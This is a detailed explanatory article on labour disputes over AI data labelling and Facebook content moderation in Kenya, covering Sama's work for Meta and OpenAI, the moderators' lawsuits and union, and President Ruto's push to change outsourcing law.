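# William Ruto and the disputes over AI data labelling and content moderation work in Kenya

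## The work in Nairobi and what the first reports revealed, 2019 to early 2023

Technology companies send some of the manual work behind their AI systems and social networks to Nairobi, the capital of Kenya. From 2022 some of the workers came into open conflict with their employers and with Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Kenya's president, William Ruto, sided with the outsourcing companies. The disputes concern two jobs, data labelling and content moderation. Data labelling, also called annotation, means sorting or tagging text, images or video by hand so that an AI system can learn from the examples. A labeller might outline every pedestrian in a street photograph or mark a paragraph as hate speech. Content moderation means reviewing posts on a platform and removing those that break its rules.

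Both jobs usually reach Kenya through a chain of contracts. A client, such as Meta or OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), pays a contractor and uses the work. The contractor hires, pays and manages the workers. This is called business process outsourcing (BPO), a term that in Kenya also covers call centres. The arrangement lets a client answer a complaint about pay or trauma by pointing to the contractor as the employer, while the contractor works to the client's price and deadlines. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) adds that small differences in unit cost can move a contract across the world, which leaves a contractor little room to pay more than its rivals.

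The contractor in the first disputes was Sama, a San Francisco firm that Leila Janah founded in 2008 as a non-profit to "give work" to very poor people. It later became a for-profit company and advertised itself as a supplier of "ethical AI". Meta first hired Sama to label data in 2017, according to *Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama* (Criddle and Murgia, 2023), and within two years the Nairobi office was also moderating Facebook posts. Nairobi attracts foreign employers because its workforce is educated and mostly speaks English, and because jobs are so scarce that people accept low wages (Coda Story, 2023).

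Ruto won the presidency in August 2022 on a promise of jobs. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on their working conditions, reports that he has promised a million jobs in IT-enabled services. It also cites a World Bank estimate of 11.9% unemployment among Kenyans aged 15 to 24.

### The Facebook moderators

On 14 February 2022, TIME magazine published *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Perrigo, 2022), an investigation of Sama's Facebook office. It drew on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees and on hundreds of pages of emails, payslips and contracts. Nearly 200 people worked in the office, and together they spoke at least 11 African languages. They covered all of sub-Saharan Africa for Facebook, including Ethiopia during its civil war.

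Sama had advertised across Africa for people willing to move to Kenya. A former moderator's account for Data Workers' Inquiry (2024) lists recruits from Kenya, Ethiopia, Uganda, Rwanda, South Africa, Nigeria, Burundi, Somalia and Namibia, most of whom were at first thrilled to be working for Facebook. Several of Perrigo's interviewees said that nobody had warned them what the job involved, and two had answered advertisements for call-centre agents. Daniel Motaung, a 27-year-old South African graduate, said that he learned what he would be watching only after he had moved to Nairobi and Sama had asked him to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Sama (2022) called such accounts "completely inaccurate" and said that it trained recruiters to share sample content from the first interview. But it also told Perrigo that it had changed its induction to "be more transparent about what to expect". These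 two statements are easy to reconcile only if Sama introduced the samples after it recruited Motaung.

The material included killings, suicides and sexual violence. Moderators had about 50 seconds to decide on each item, a pace of nearly 580 items in eight hours at the screen, and had to agree with a senior reviewer at least 84% of the time. Meta replied that it asks contractors to let moderators take as much time as they need. Sama did not answer questions about its targets. Two moderators resigned after doctors diagnosed them with mental illnesses, including post-traumatic stress disorder. Many others described trauma but could not afford a diagnosis. Sama replied that moderators had one-to-one counselling on demand at any hour and an hour and a half of meal and wellness breaks a day. However, a former Sama counsellor told Perrigo that managers repeatedly refused moderators' requests for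 breaks because of productivity. This account is harder to dismiss than a general complaint because the counsellor's job was to provide the care.

The payslips showed that foreign moderators earned about 60,000 Kenyan shillings ($528) a month before tax, or roughly $2.20 an hour after tax. Kenyans, who did not get the relocation bonus, took home about $1.46 an hour. Sama replied that it paid moderators three times the minimum wage and twice the living wage. The first claim depends on which minimum is used, because Kenya's legal minimum varies by occupation and place, as DW explains. Grant Thornton's *Wage Guide 2018* (2019) lists monthly minimums in Nairobi at the time of 13,572.90 shillings for a general labourer and 20,904.90 for a clerk or receptionist.

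On 1 March 2022, two weeks after the report, Sama raised every moderator's pay by 20,000 shillings a month, which TIME put at a rise of between 30% and 50%. A Sama human resources director told staff that the rise would have come with or without the article. If 20,000 shillings was a 50% rise for the lowest paid, they had been earning about 40,000 before tax, which is 2.9 times the labourer's minimum but only 1.9 times the clerk's. Sama's claim about the minimum wage was therefore roughly right against the lowest urban rate, but it overstated pay relative to the rate for office work. Fairwork later found that Sama's living-wage calculation left dependants out of the food budget. If Sama used the same method in 2022, "twice the living wage" overstated how far the pay would go for anyone with a family.

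Sama and the moderators also disagreed about hours, which affects any figure for hourly pay. Sama said it capped the week at 37.4 hours. Moderators told TIME that this counted only the time they spent logged in and looking at content, and their contracts allowed up to 45 hours without extra pay.

The most serious charge concerned dismissals. In July 2019 Motaung and his colleagues formed the Alliance, a group of more than 100 moderators, and drew up a petition that demanded double pay, among other things, and threatened a strike if management did not engage with them within seven days. Two executives flew in from San Francisco. Three participants said one of the executives told them to leave the Alliance or lose their jobs, and signatures began to disappear from the petition. Sama suspended Motaung and on 20 August dismissed him for gross misconduct, alleging that he had bullied colleagues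 and put the relationship with Facebook "at great risk". He called the bullying charge ridiculous and said he had been preparing papers to register a union. Jason White, another member of the Alliance, said Sama dismissed him about a year later, after he kept asking about tax deductions and work permits.

Sama replied that "there never was a strike or labor action." It said that its executives had come to hear concerns in person and that it had dismissed three employees for breaking workplace rules. Foxglove, a London legal charity that was backing Motaung, pointed out in *Sama’s response to TIME’s exposé on Facebook moderators* (2022) that Sama was denying something nobody had alleged. Foxglove is not neutral, but it is right on this point, because Perrigo had written that the workers backed down before the deadline. The important question is whether Sama dismissed Motaung for organising,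 which Kenyan law forbids, or for coercing his colleagues, and he took it to court in May 2022.

### Labelling abuse for OpenAI

TIME's second investigation appeared on 18 January 2023, seven weeks after the release of ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) relied on four anonymous Sama employees and hundreds of pages of internal documents from OpenAI and Sama. These workers were data labellers, not moderators. They read passages of text describing sexual abuse, violence and hate, and labelled them so that a machine could learn to recognise such text.

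OpenAI needed the labels because GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, tended to produce violent, sexist and racist text. It had learned from hundreds of billions of words taken from the internet, too many for people to read and clean. OpenAI's remedy was a classifier, a program that scores how likely a passage is to belong to each of several forbidden categories.

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), researchers at OpenAI, describe in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* how they built a classifier for harmful text. They first defined sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and graded some of these by severity, so that a call to kill the members of a group counts as worse than an insult to them. Human labellers then tagged passages by following written instructions. Where outside labellers and OpenAI's auditors disagreed, the researchers reviewed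 the cases and clarified the instructions. They trained the classifier on the tagged passages to give high scores to text like the examples people had marked. The classifier then scored new text from OpenAI's users, and the researchers sent back for labelling some passages chosen at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where its predictions were least certain. They then trained the classifier again.

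The selection step is necessary because the worst material is rare. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, and hateful threats in 0.017%. Selecting by score let them find up to 22 times as many undesired examples. Because this step selects for abuse, a labeller in such a system sees it far more often than an ordinary reader would.

A finished classifier can check each of a chatbot's replies before the user sees it and block those that score too high. It can also pick out passages to remove from training text before the next model learns from them. OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's employees had contributed to a detection tool that OpenAI eventually built into ChatGPT, and that their work had also helped to clean training data.

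Some passages were hard even for people to classify. In March 2022 a Sama labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story in which consent was ambiguous should count as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contained no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment.

### The contracts and the pay

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, and began sending it text that November. Around three dozen workers worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Three of them said Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Sama said the figure was 70. A worker would have about two minutes per passage at 250 a shift and nearly eight at 70. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

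OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. The table compares that rate with the hourly pay that workers took home after tax.

| Worker | Take-home pay per hour | Share of $12.50 | Remainder | Source of the pay figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior labeller, lowest | $1.32 | 10.6% | $11.18 | Perrigo |
| Junior labeller, all targets exceeded | $1.44 | 11.5% | $11.06 | Perrigo |
| Quality analyst, all targets met | $2.00 | 16.0% | $10.50 | Perrigo |
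| Lowest on the project | $1.46 | 11.7% | $11.04 | Sama's statement |
| Highest on the project | $3.74 | 29.9% | $8.76 | Sama's statement |

Sama would not say which jobs paid towards the top of its range. At the bottom, the two accounts of junior pay differ by only 14 cents an hour. Sama said that the $12.50 an hour OpenAI paid also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, and the workers' taxes came out of it as well. Without a breakdown of those costs, nobody can tell how much Sama kept. Junior labellers' wages were a small part of the price, since doubling their take-home pay would have cost $1.32 an hour plus tax, or somewhat more than a tenth of what OpenAI was paying.

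The pay was less clearly low by Kenyan standards than the dollar figures suggest. Perrigo compared it with the minimum for a Nairobi receptionist, $1.52 an hour. That matches the legal rate of 188.30 shillings, but this is a pre-tax rate for people hired by the hour, and the labellers had monthly salaries. Junior labellers received a basic 21,000 shillings a month, 95 shillings more than the monthly minimum for a receptionist or clerk. *The Regulation of Wages (General) Order, 1982* (Kenya Law) requires employers who provide no housing to add a 15% allowance, which brings the clerk's minimum to about 24,040 shillings. A monthly bonus of around $70 for working with explicit material raised the labellers' pay to nearly 30,000 shillings at Perrigo's exchange rate. Kenya's wage tables don't list data labellers, so a clerk is only the nearest comparison, but on that comparison Sama paid the minimum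 plus a supplement for reading descriptions of abuse.

All four employees said that the work had scarred them mentally. Sama offered sessions with counsellors, but the four said these were unhelpful and rare because of the pressure to produce. Two said that they could attend only group sessions, and Perrigo reported that Sama's managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama called this "incorrect" and said that licensed therapists were available at any time, alone or in groups. The workers did not deny that they were entitled to counselling, so they may have had the right to sessions but too little time to attend them. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling, and that its own "previous understanding" had been that workers could have one-to-one sessions, could refuse tasks without penalty and would have limits on their exposure to explicit material.

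### Why the work ended

Sama stopped the OpenAI work eight months early and delivered its last batch in March 2022. Both companies said OpenAI had not paid the full $200,000, and OpenAI said the work was worth about $150,000.

There are two explanations for the early end. Sama's explanation concerns a separate pilot project in February 2022, in which it collected 1,400 sexual and violent images for OpenAI for $787.50. A billing document classed some of them as child sexual abuse material. Sama said that OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories only after the work had begun, that its East African staff objected, and that it then cancelled all its work for OpenAI. It also dismissed the people who had accepted the request without proper checks. OpenAI said that it had never wanted such material and blamed a miscommunication. It said that it had not opened the files and so could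 not confirm their contents.

The four employees told Perrigo that their managers had given them another reason, TIME's report on the Facebook office. On 17 February, three days after that report, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior staff that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The timing supports the employees' account, but the image project fell in the same month, so both their account and Sama's may well be true. Most of the labellers were transferred to other work without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One recalled that when managers said they wanted to spare the workers such material, the workers replied that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families."

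On 10 January 2023, before the OpenAI story appeared, Sama announced that it would also give up content moderation, along with all language work, by March and keep to labelling images. It blamed the economic climate. Its Meta contract had been worth $3.9 million in 2022, according to internal documents that TIME reviewed. Foxglove, citing workers, named the Luxembourg firm Majorel as Sama's successor. Gonzalez later told the BBC, in an interview that MyJoyOnline carried, that with hindsight Sama should not have taken the Facebook work. About 200 people lost their jobs in the closure, which Criddle and Murgia reported left several of them without permits to work in Kenya.

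## Lawsuits, a union and a petition to parliament, 2022 to 2024

Daniel Motaung sued over his dismissal in May 2022 in the Employment and Labour Relations Court, which hears Kenya's workplace disputes. In March 2023 the moderators who were losing their jobs in the closure of Sama's Facebook office filed their own suit. Both suits raised the question of whether workers hired by a contractor can sue its client in Kenya when the client is a foreign company not registered there. Judges repeatedly answered parts of this question up to September 2024, but only in rulings before trial, and none finally decided whether Meta or its contractors had wronged anyone.

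### Who sued whom, and for how much

Motaung sued Sama's Kenyan company and two Meta companies, one American and one Irish, in Petition E071 of 2022. (Kenyan law calls a suit over constitutional rights a petition.) According to Kenya's Court of Appeal in *Meta Platforms, Inc & another v Motaung & another* (2023), he asked for 16 remedies, including a declaration that the companies had violated his rights and those of all the Facebook moderators engaged through Sama. Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, lists his allegations as human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support, union busting and violations of privacy and dignity. Sama replied that it had dismissed him lawfully. It also argued that he had no standing to sue in Kenya because he was a foreigner living outside the country, and that he could not sue on behalf of people he had not named.

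The moderators' case is Petition E052 of 2023. Forty-three moderators filed it on 20 March 2023, with Kiana Monique Arendse named first, and added Majorel's Kenyan company to the companies Motaung had sued. They called the closure a sham redundancy. Meta still needed moderators, they said, and had engaged Majorel on condition that it hired nobody from Sama, all in retaliation for Motaung's suit. Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court, in *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), set out the damages they wanted for each moderator:

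| Ground | Shillings per moderator | Companies asked to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair labour practices | 10 million | Meta, Sama |
| Violation of constitutional rights | 20 million | Meta, Sama |
| Damage to mental health | 20 million | Meta, Sama |
| Refusal to hire former Sama moderators | 1 million | Meta, Majorel |

They also asked for their jobs back, a year's gross pay for unfair dismissal, and lifelong treatment for any mental illness the work had caused. They wanted a salary of 400,000 shillings a month, backdated to the day each of them started. Sama had paid foreign moderators 60,000 a month.

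Reported numbers of moderators range from 183 to 187. The labour court's list of April 2023 has 183 entries, including one repeated name. In *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), Kenya's Court of Appeal numbered the moderators 4 to 187 among the parties, a total of 184. The figure of 187 therefore includes three companies, two belonging to Meta and one to Majorel. Press reports from the same year mostly give 185.

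A more serious confusion concerns the $1.6 billion that Associated Press, in *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*, attached to the moderators' case. The figure almost certainly belongs to a third suit, where Nothias places it. Two Ethiopian researchers and a Kenyan rights group filed that suit in the High Court in December 2022, asking Meta for a fund for victims of hateful posts during Ethiopia's civil war. In the moderators' case, the damages in the table come to 51 million shillings each, or about $65 million for 184 people at the exchange rate in the Associated Press report. Adding backdated pay from March 2019, when Sama began moderating, and a year's salary at the higher rate would still leave the total below $100 million. The treatment costs and interest have no stated amount, but they would have to exceed $8 million a person to make up the difference. Nothias's overview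 also contains a mistake, as it heads the moderators' case with Motaung's name and the Ethiopian suit with Arendse's.

### Whether a Kenyan court could hear a case against Meta

Meta asked the labour court to drop it from the Motaung case. It argued that its two companies were neither resident nor trading in Kenya, that the Kenyan constitution did not bind them, and that Motaung's contract was with Sama. He had also not obtained the court's permission to serve papers on a defendant abroad. Motaung answered that Meta sold advertising and paid taxes in Kenya, that it had assigned and supervised his work, and that the violations had happened in a Nairobi office.

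Justice Jacob Gakeri accepted much of Meta's argument. In *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Ltd t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023), the ruling of Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court on 6 February, he held that Motaung had to prove that Meta did business in Kenya. Motaung had not shown a registered office, and most of his documents were printouts from the internet. Gakeri was "not satisfied" that the court had assumed jurisdiction over Meta. However, he refused to remove Meta from the case, because its relationship with Sama depended on evidence the court had not yet heard, and he gave Motaung the chance to serve the papers properly.

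Nothias misreads this ruling as an acceptance that Meta has extensive operations in Kenya. The words Nothias quotes come from Gakeri's summary of Motaung's argument. Meta appealed and asked for the case to be halted until the appeal was decided. The Court of Appeal refused in July 2023. It accepted that the appeal was arguable, but held that Meta had not shown that winning it would be worthless if the case continued in the meantime. In January 2024, nearly a year after his first ruling, Gakeri gave Motaung permission to serve Meta in the United States and Ireland, as Mwananchi reported in *Meta loses bid to get out of rights violations case*.

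On the day they filed, the moderators got permission to serve Meta abroad, which avoided this delay. Meta again objected that it was foreign and not the employer, and accused the moderators of concealing that Sama alone employed them. Sama and Majorel took no part in the argument. On 20 April 2023 Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi dismissed the objection. He held that the alleged violations had taken place in Kenya and that it was "immaterial" whether they occurred in a physical or a virtual space. He added that a person with control and authority over others can violate their rights without having a contract with them. The moderators could therefore try to hold Meta liable even if Sama turned out to be their only employer. He left the question of whether Meta employed them for the trial.

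### The ruling that made Meta the principal employer

The moderators had also asked for orders to protect their jobs until the trial. Nderi was on leave, so Justice Byram Ongaya of Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court heard the request and ruled on 2 June 2023. The evidence in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023) included sworn accounts of the work. Mahlet Yilma, who had answered an advertisement in Ethiopia for call-centre agents, said that moderators had to judge a video from its first and last 15 seconds, spend no more than a minute on each item and get through 500 to 1,000 items a day.

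Sama said it was the employer and Meta was only a customer. It said it had held consultation meetings and needed no criteria for choosing whom to dismiss, because it was abolishing every moderator's job. Meta said it did not recruit moderators and had no part in the redundancy. Majorel said that it alone decided whom to hire, that it had already leased offices and trained staff, and that money could compensate the moderators if they won.

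Ongaya began with the Employment Act, whose definition of an employer includes an employer's "agent, foreman, manager or factor". He combined it with a test from an English case, *Cable & Wireless v Muscat*. Under that test, the employer must provide the work, pay for it directly or indirectly, and have control, and the worker must do the work. Sama's witness had confirmed that the moderators could work only in a Meta system called SRT. Ongaya found that Meta used SRT to send them each item, set their speed and accuracy targets, and track their time, including bathroom breaks. Sama's managers copied the performance figures from SRT onto the payslips. Ongaya concluded that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer and that Sama was its agent.

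Foxglove announced in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* that Facebook, "not Sama", was the "true employer". That went further than the ruling, because Ongaya held that an agent was an employer too. He also said that Meta was entitled to outsource the work. But Meta's position was weakened because no company had produced the outsourcing contract, and Sama spoke of an unnamed contractor between itself and Meta. Without the contract, Ongaya could not see who had taken on which duties to the workers. He contrasted this with a 2022 case in which the labour court had seen the outsourcing agreement and found the contractor to be the sole employer. On this reasoning, Meta might still have avoided being found an employer at trial by showing a contract that clearly gave the duties to Sama.

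As for the redundancy, Ongaya found no valid reason for it, since Meta still had the work to give. Sama had told its staff both that Meta had declined to renew the contract and that Sama itself was leaving moderation. He then granted nearly everything the moderators had asked for until the trial:

- Meta and Sama were not to dismiss the moderators or worsen their terms, and contracts about to expire would run until after the trial.
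- Meta was not to replace them through Majorel or anyone else unless they kept their jobs on the same or better terms.
- Neither Meta nor Majorel could refuse to hire qualified people for having worked at Sama, and none of the companies could retaliate against them for suing.
- Meta and Sama had to provide proper psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling", and to regularise the papers of foreign moderators and protect them from deportation.

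Ongaya had decided who the employer was, the most important factual dispute in the case, largely without evidence from Meta, a weakness in the ruling that the companies soon used. He had struck out Majorel's sworn statements because the lawyer who certified them had no practising certificate, and had rejected Meta's, which bore a future date. The companies had not yet filed their full defences.

### Failed mediation, no contempt and two appeal judgments

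The orders did not get the moderators back to work. Their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, told the court that Sama had stopped paying them. Sama said it was paying those whose contracts were still running and that the other contracts had expired. Meta's lawyer, Fred Ojiambo, said Meta had no contract with any of them and so could not owe them wages.

In August 2023 the two sides agreed to mediation by Kenya's former chief justice, Willy Mutunga, with 21 days to settle. The talks collapsed in October. Mutemi said there had been "no genuine effort from the respondents", as Muthoni reported in *Ex-Facebook staff to sue Samasource, Meta for contempt* (2023), and asked the court to return to her applications to punish the companies for contempt.

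On 7 December, Nderi refused to find the companies in contempt. He said they "did various things which they thought were lawful", according to Reuters in *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023), and accepted that Sama had had to balance its survival against the order. But he also said that sending employees on indefinite paid leave was "a constructive termination", meaning that it effectively ended their jobs, Business Daily reported in *Court dismisses contempt charges against Facebook owner Mark Zuckerberg*. Although the order had protected the moderators' jobs, he imposed no penalty. Foxglove's director, Martha Dark, took comfort in the June ruling, saying that Meta could "no longer hide behind outsourcers", according to Reuters in *Kenyan judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023).

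That ruling lasted another nine months. On 20 September 2024 the same three judges of the Court of Appeal delivered two judgments. One, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), dismissed Meta's appeals against the jurisdiction rulings of February and April 2023, so both cases could go to trial. Meta had repeated that it had no real or virtual presence in Kenya. Mutemi replied that a company with millions of Kenyan users can carry on business there without an office, and cited an Australian ruling on an American company with many online customers in Australia. The judges left it to a trial to decide whether Meta did business in Kenya and whether it employed the moderators, because these were questions of fact.

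The other judgment set aside the June 2023 ruling "in its entirety" after appeals by all three companies. Sama argued that extending expired contracts amounted to reinstating people before anyone had proved they should have their jobs back, and that the only medical report in evidence was of one case of insomnia. Meta said that it could not change contracts it had not signed or issue work permits. Majorel's lawyer argued that the orders had stopped its business in Kenya and 25 other countries, and said that it had dismissed more than 200 of its own staff in December 2023 as a result, about as many people as the Sama moderators whose jobs the orders were meant to save.

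Mutemi answered that the finding about the employer was an observation, and that only orders can be appealed. She also argued that damages could not compensate for mental illness or suicide. The judges held that a court deciding on temporary protection should ask whether the applicants have a serious case, whether they face harm that money cannot repair and, if in doubt, which side would suffer more. They said Ongaya had instead been "actually writing a final judgment", and that his finding about the employer could still prejudice the trial even though he had left it out of his formal orders.

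The judges objected to Ongaya deciding these matters before trial, but did not say he was wrong about SRT or Meta's control. The moderators can make the same case at trial, but they cannot cite his finding as settled. The appeal judges also dismissed the moderators' original application, which ended the temporary orders of March 2023, since those were to last only until the application was decided. Much of the coverage missed this judgment. The Associated Press reported only Meta's defeat, and Nothias's later overview describes the June ruling without mentioning its reversal. Muthoni's *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (2024) reported both judgments.

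### What became of the orders to state agencies

Ongaya had also told five interested parties, which were neither suing nor being sued, to review how the law protected the health and safety of people doing digital work and to report back to him. They were also to review employers' and employees' duties in the sector. The five were the Kenya National Human Rights and Equality Commission, the Attorney General, the ministries of labour and health, and the Central Organisation of Trade Unions, a union federation. All five had received the court papers, but none had come to court.

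It is unclear whether any of them ever reported. The appeal judgment mentions no report. The judges cancelled these orders along with everything else, reasoning that carrying them out would leave nothing on the subject to decide at trial. They also wrongly described the orders as directed at the companies that were appealing.

By then Ruto's government had supported the companies' appeals against the June ruling, which gave the moderators interim protection. Its lawyer, who represented the Attorney General and the ministries of labour, health and foreign affairs, argued that extending the moderators' contracts would unjustly enrich them, because they had always known the contracts would end. She stayed neutral on whether Meta could be sued in Kenya.

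### The union and the parliamentary petition

On 1 May 2023, while the moderators were waiting for Ongaya's ruling, more than 150 workers met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. TIME reported that they had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT through outsourcing companies. The Alliance that Motaung helped to start in 2019 had existed inside a single office, where managers could pressure each member. A union across several contractors would be harder to break up that way.

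A vote alone gives a union little legal power in Kenya. The constitution protects the right to form a union, but the union must register with the state, and an employer has to bargain with it only if it represents a majority of the employees concerned. It is unclear whether the African Content Moderators Union ever completed registration. Even if it did, the closure at Sama and the dismissals at Majorel had removed many of the people it would have needed for a majority.

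Neither suit was about the work of the labellers who had read abusive text for OpenAI, and OpenAI was not a defendant. In July 2023 four of these labellers, Richard Mathenge, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya, petitioned the National Assembly. They asked it to investigate conditions at Sama and other companies doing outsourced work for technology firms, and how the labour ministry had protected young workers. They also asked for a law to regulate the outsourcing of harmful work, and for a change to the safety legislation so that exposure to harmful content would count as an occupational hazard. This last request largely overlapped with the review Ongaya had ordered a month earlier. It is unclear whether the Assembly debated the petition or any committee reported on it.

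## Ruto's defence of outsourcing and the attempt to change the law, 2023 to 2025

While the moderators and labellers waited for the courts and parliament, Ruto promised the outsourcing companies a change in the law, which he justified by the need for jobs. Foreign companies can buy moderation, labelling and call-centre work in many countries, so Kenya has to compete for it with India and the Philippines, which dominate the industry, and with neighbours such as Uganda. On this view, a lawsuit that drives a contractor away deprives young Kenyans of work.

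Ruto first promised to change the law at an event with Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, in March 2024. According to SOMO's *Kenya*, an article by a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, he thanked Meta for considering Kenya for outsourced work and said "we are reworking the legislation in Kenya to make it much easier" for outsourcing firms to work with young Kenyans. SOMO calls the event an Independence Day celebration, but that holiday falls on 12 December. Ruto probably spoke at or around his meeting with Clegg at State House in Nairobi, which a photo caption in Kenyans.co.ke's *Ruto Intervenes to Save Meta From Prosecution in Kenya* dates to 18 March. Meta was then appealing against the rulings that let the moderators sue it in Kenya.

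Ruto's target of a million jobs in IT-enabled services is far above any published count of existing jobs. Sama and Majorel have together employed more than 3,000 Kenyans, about 0.3% of the target, according to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*, although many other firms also do outsourced work in Kenya. In Ruto (2024), *Remarks by H.E. William Samoei Ruto*, a speech to the Kenya Private Sector Alliance on 10 December, he said that removing barriers was attracting investors and creating jobs. He set a target of $10 billion a year in foreign direct investment by 2027, and credited easier business rules with more than 230 billion shillings of investment, about $1.8 billion at the exchange rate he quoted. He gave no number for outsourcing jobs, so nobody can check how many his policy has created or how many the lawsuits have eliminated.

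### Remotasks and the letter to Biden

Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, withdrew from Kenya in March 2024, the month of Clegg's visit. It had paid its workers by the task. It is unclear how much notice they got, how many of them lost their income, why Scale AI left and whether any Kenyan official responded. In Foxglove's *We need jobs*, Joan Kinyua, who sat on a steering committee of Kenyan Remotasks workers, said the closure "took our livelihoods out of our hands" and that Scale AI had raised another $1 billion that week.

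The withdrawal showed that platform workers would find it harder than Sama's employees to challenge the loss of their jobs in court. When Sama closed its moderation office, its employees had contracts and payslips and could challenge the redundancy in the labour court. People who take tasks from a website would first have to persuade a court that they were employees. They would also have to pursue a company in San Francisco, because there was no local contractor to sue instead.

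Kinyua was speaking in May 2024, during Ruto's state visit to the United States, the first by an African leader in nearly two decades. The two governments were negotiating a trade and investment partnership, which Ruto wanted to bring jobs with American technology companies. Foxglove coordinated an open letter to President Joe Biden from 97 data labellers, moderators and other AI workers in Nairobi. The workers asked him to make the partnership require American technology companies to obey international law. Willy Mutunga, the former chief justice who had mediated in the moderators' case, endorsed the letter.

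The signatories did not oppose outsourcing, but they disagreed with Ruto about whether better enforcement would drive jobs away. Kauna Malgwi, of the African Content Moderators Union, said everyone wanted more jobs in Kenya, "but not at any cost". Ruto's government had backed the companies in the Court of Appeal on the Monday of that week.

### The town hall and the two bills

On 9 December 2024, at a town hall meeting in Nairobi, Ruto looked round the room for a representative of Sama. He said that people had taken the company to court and that it had had "real trouble". He then announced that "we have changed the law" and assured the company that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". He said that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda "because many of us were giving them trouble".

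Ruto also said of Sama, "They really bothered me." This most likely means that the company had pressed him for help. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) similarly says that the contractor "took its problem to the President". Workers who later challenged the bill in court went further, saying Ruto had admitted that Sama "begged him for protection", as Mutura (2025) reported in *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*. Those words do not appear in SOMO's transcription of his remarks to Sama. Ruto's words are good evidence that Sama complained to him, but they do not show what it asked for.

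The law had not changed. Two bills titled the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024, were before parliament. Only one dealt with outsourcing, and it had not yet had its first reading. The dates in the table come from two pages by Mzalendo, a group that monitors parliament. *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024) covers the National Assembly bill, and a page with the same title covers the Senate bill.

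| | National Assembly business bill (No. 49) | Senate outsourcing bill (No. 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Kimani Ichung'wah, majority leader | Aaron Cheruiyot, majority leader |
| Main subjects | Banking, credit, product standards, economic zones | Investment, employment, housing, land, counterfeit goods |
| Changes the Employment Act | No | Yes |
| First reading | 13 November 2024 | 18 March 2025 |
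| Third reading | 4 December 2024 | 7 August 2025 |
| President's signature | 11 December 2024 | None recorded |

The Parliament of Kenya listed nine Acts that the National Assembly business bill would amend, and the Employment Act was not among them. *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025), a summary by the accounting firm EY of the law Ruto signed, does not mention the Employment Act either. The law's main changes included raising the capital that banks must hold and bringing more lenders under the central bank. It took effect on 27 December, according to Kenya Law's *Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2024).

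Ruto may have confused the two bills. TIME reported that he said he was preparing to sign a bill, and on 9 December the National Assembly business bill was the one of that name awaiting his signature. In a post quoted by Kenyans.co.ke, Cheruiyot had also described his own proposal as "a two-part bill", which could refer to both bills. Ruto may instead have treated the Senate outsourcing bill as certain to pass. His office did not respond to TIME. In either case, he told a company with two lawsuits pending that it had a protection that did not exist.

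### What clause 11 would change

The Senate outsourcing bill would not give Sama that protection either. Clause 11 adds a new section, 5A, to the Employment Act, with two duties for any employer that operates as an outsourcing company or provides IT-enabled services:

- It must make sure that employees have the tools they need, even if the tools belong to a "third beneficiary" of their work, in practice the client.
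- It must answer for "any claim raised by an employee" that concerns the employment contract, and may not argue in its defence that it "was not in fact the beneficiary" of the employee's work.

A contractor could therefore no longer avoid a claim by arguing that its client had benefited from the work. TechCabal interpreted the clause as a measure to hold outsourcing firms liable. A commercial lawyer told the publication that the rule might deter such firms from coming to Kenya, the opposite of what Ruto wanted.

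Other clauses support the view that the bill protects workers. Clause 10 extends the definition of an employee to people who work remotely or on site in outsourcing. Clause 12 makes a similar change to the safety law and counts remote locations as workplaces. But clause 10 still defines an employer as someone who has entered into a contract of service, so a platform like Remotasks could deny that it employed anyone. The bill also does not make exposure to harmful content an occupational hazard, a change four labellers had requested in their 2023 petition to parliament.

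Critics of the bill object that it shields client companies from liability. According to TIME, the text "explicitly prevents" companies such as Meta and OpenAI from being drawn into lawsuits against their contractors. Mutura reported the workers' argument that it makes contractors "solely liable". Clause 11, as introduced, makes the contractor responsible but does not specify whether anyone else can be responsible too. It neither contains the word "solely" nor bars lawsuits against clients, so TIME's "explicitly" is wrong.

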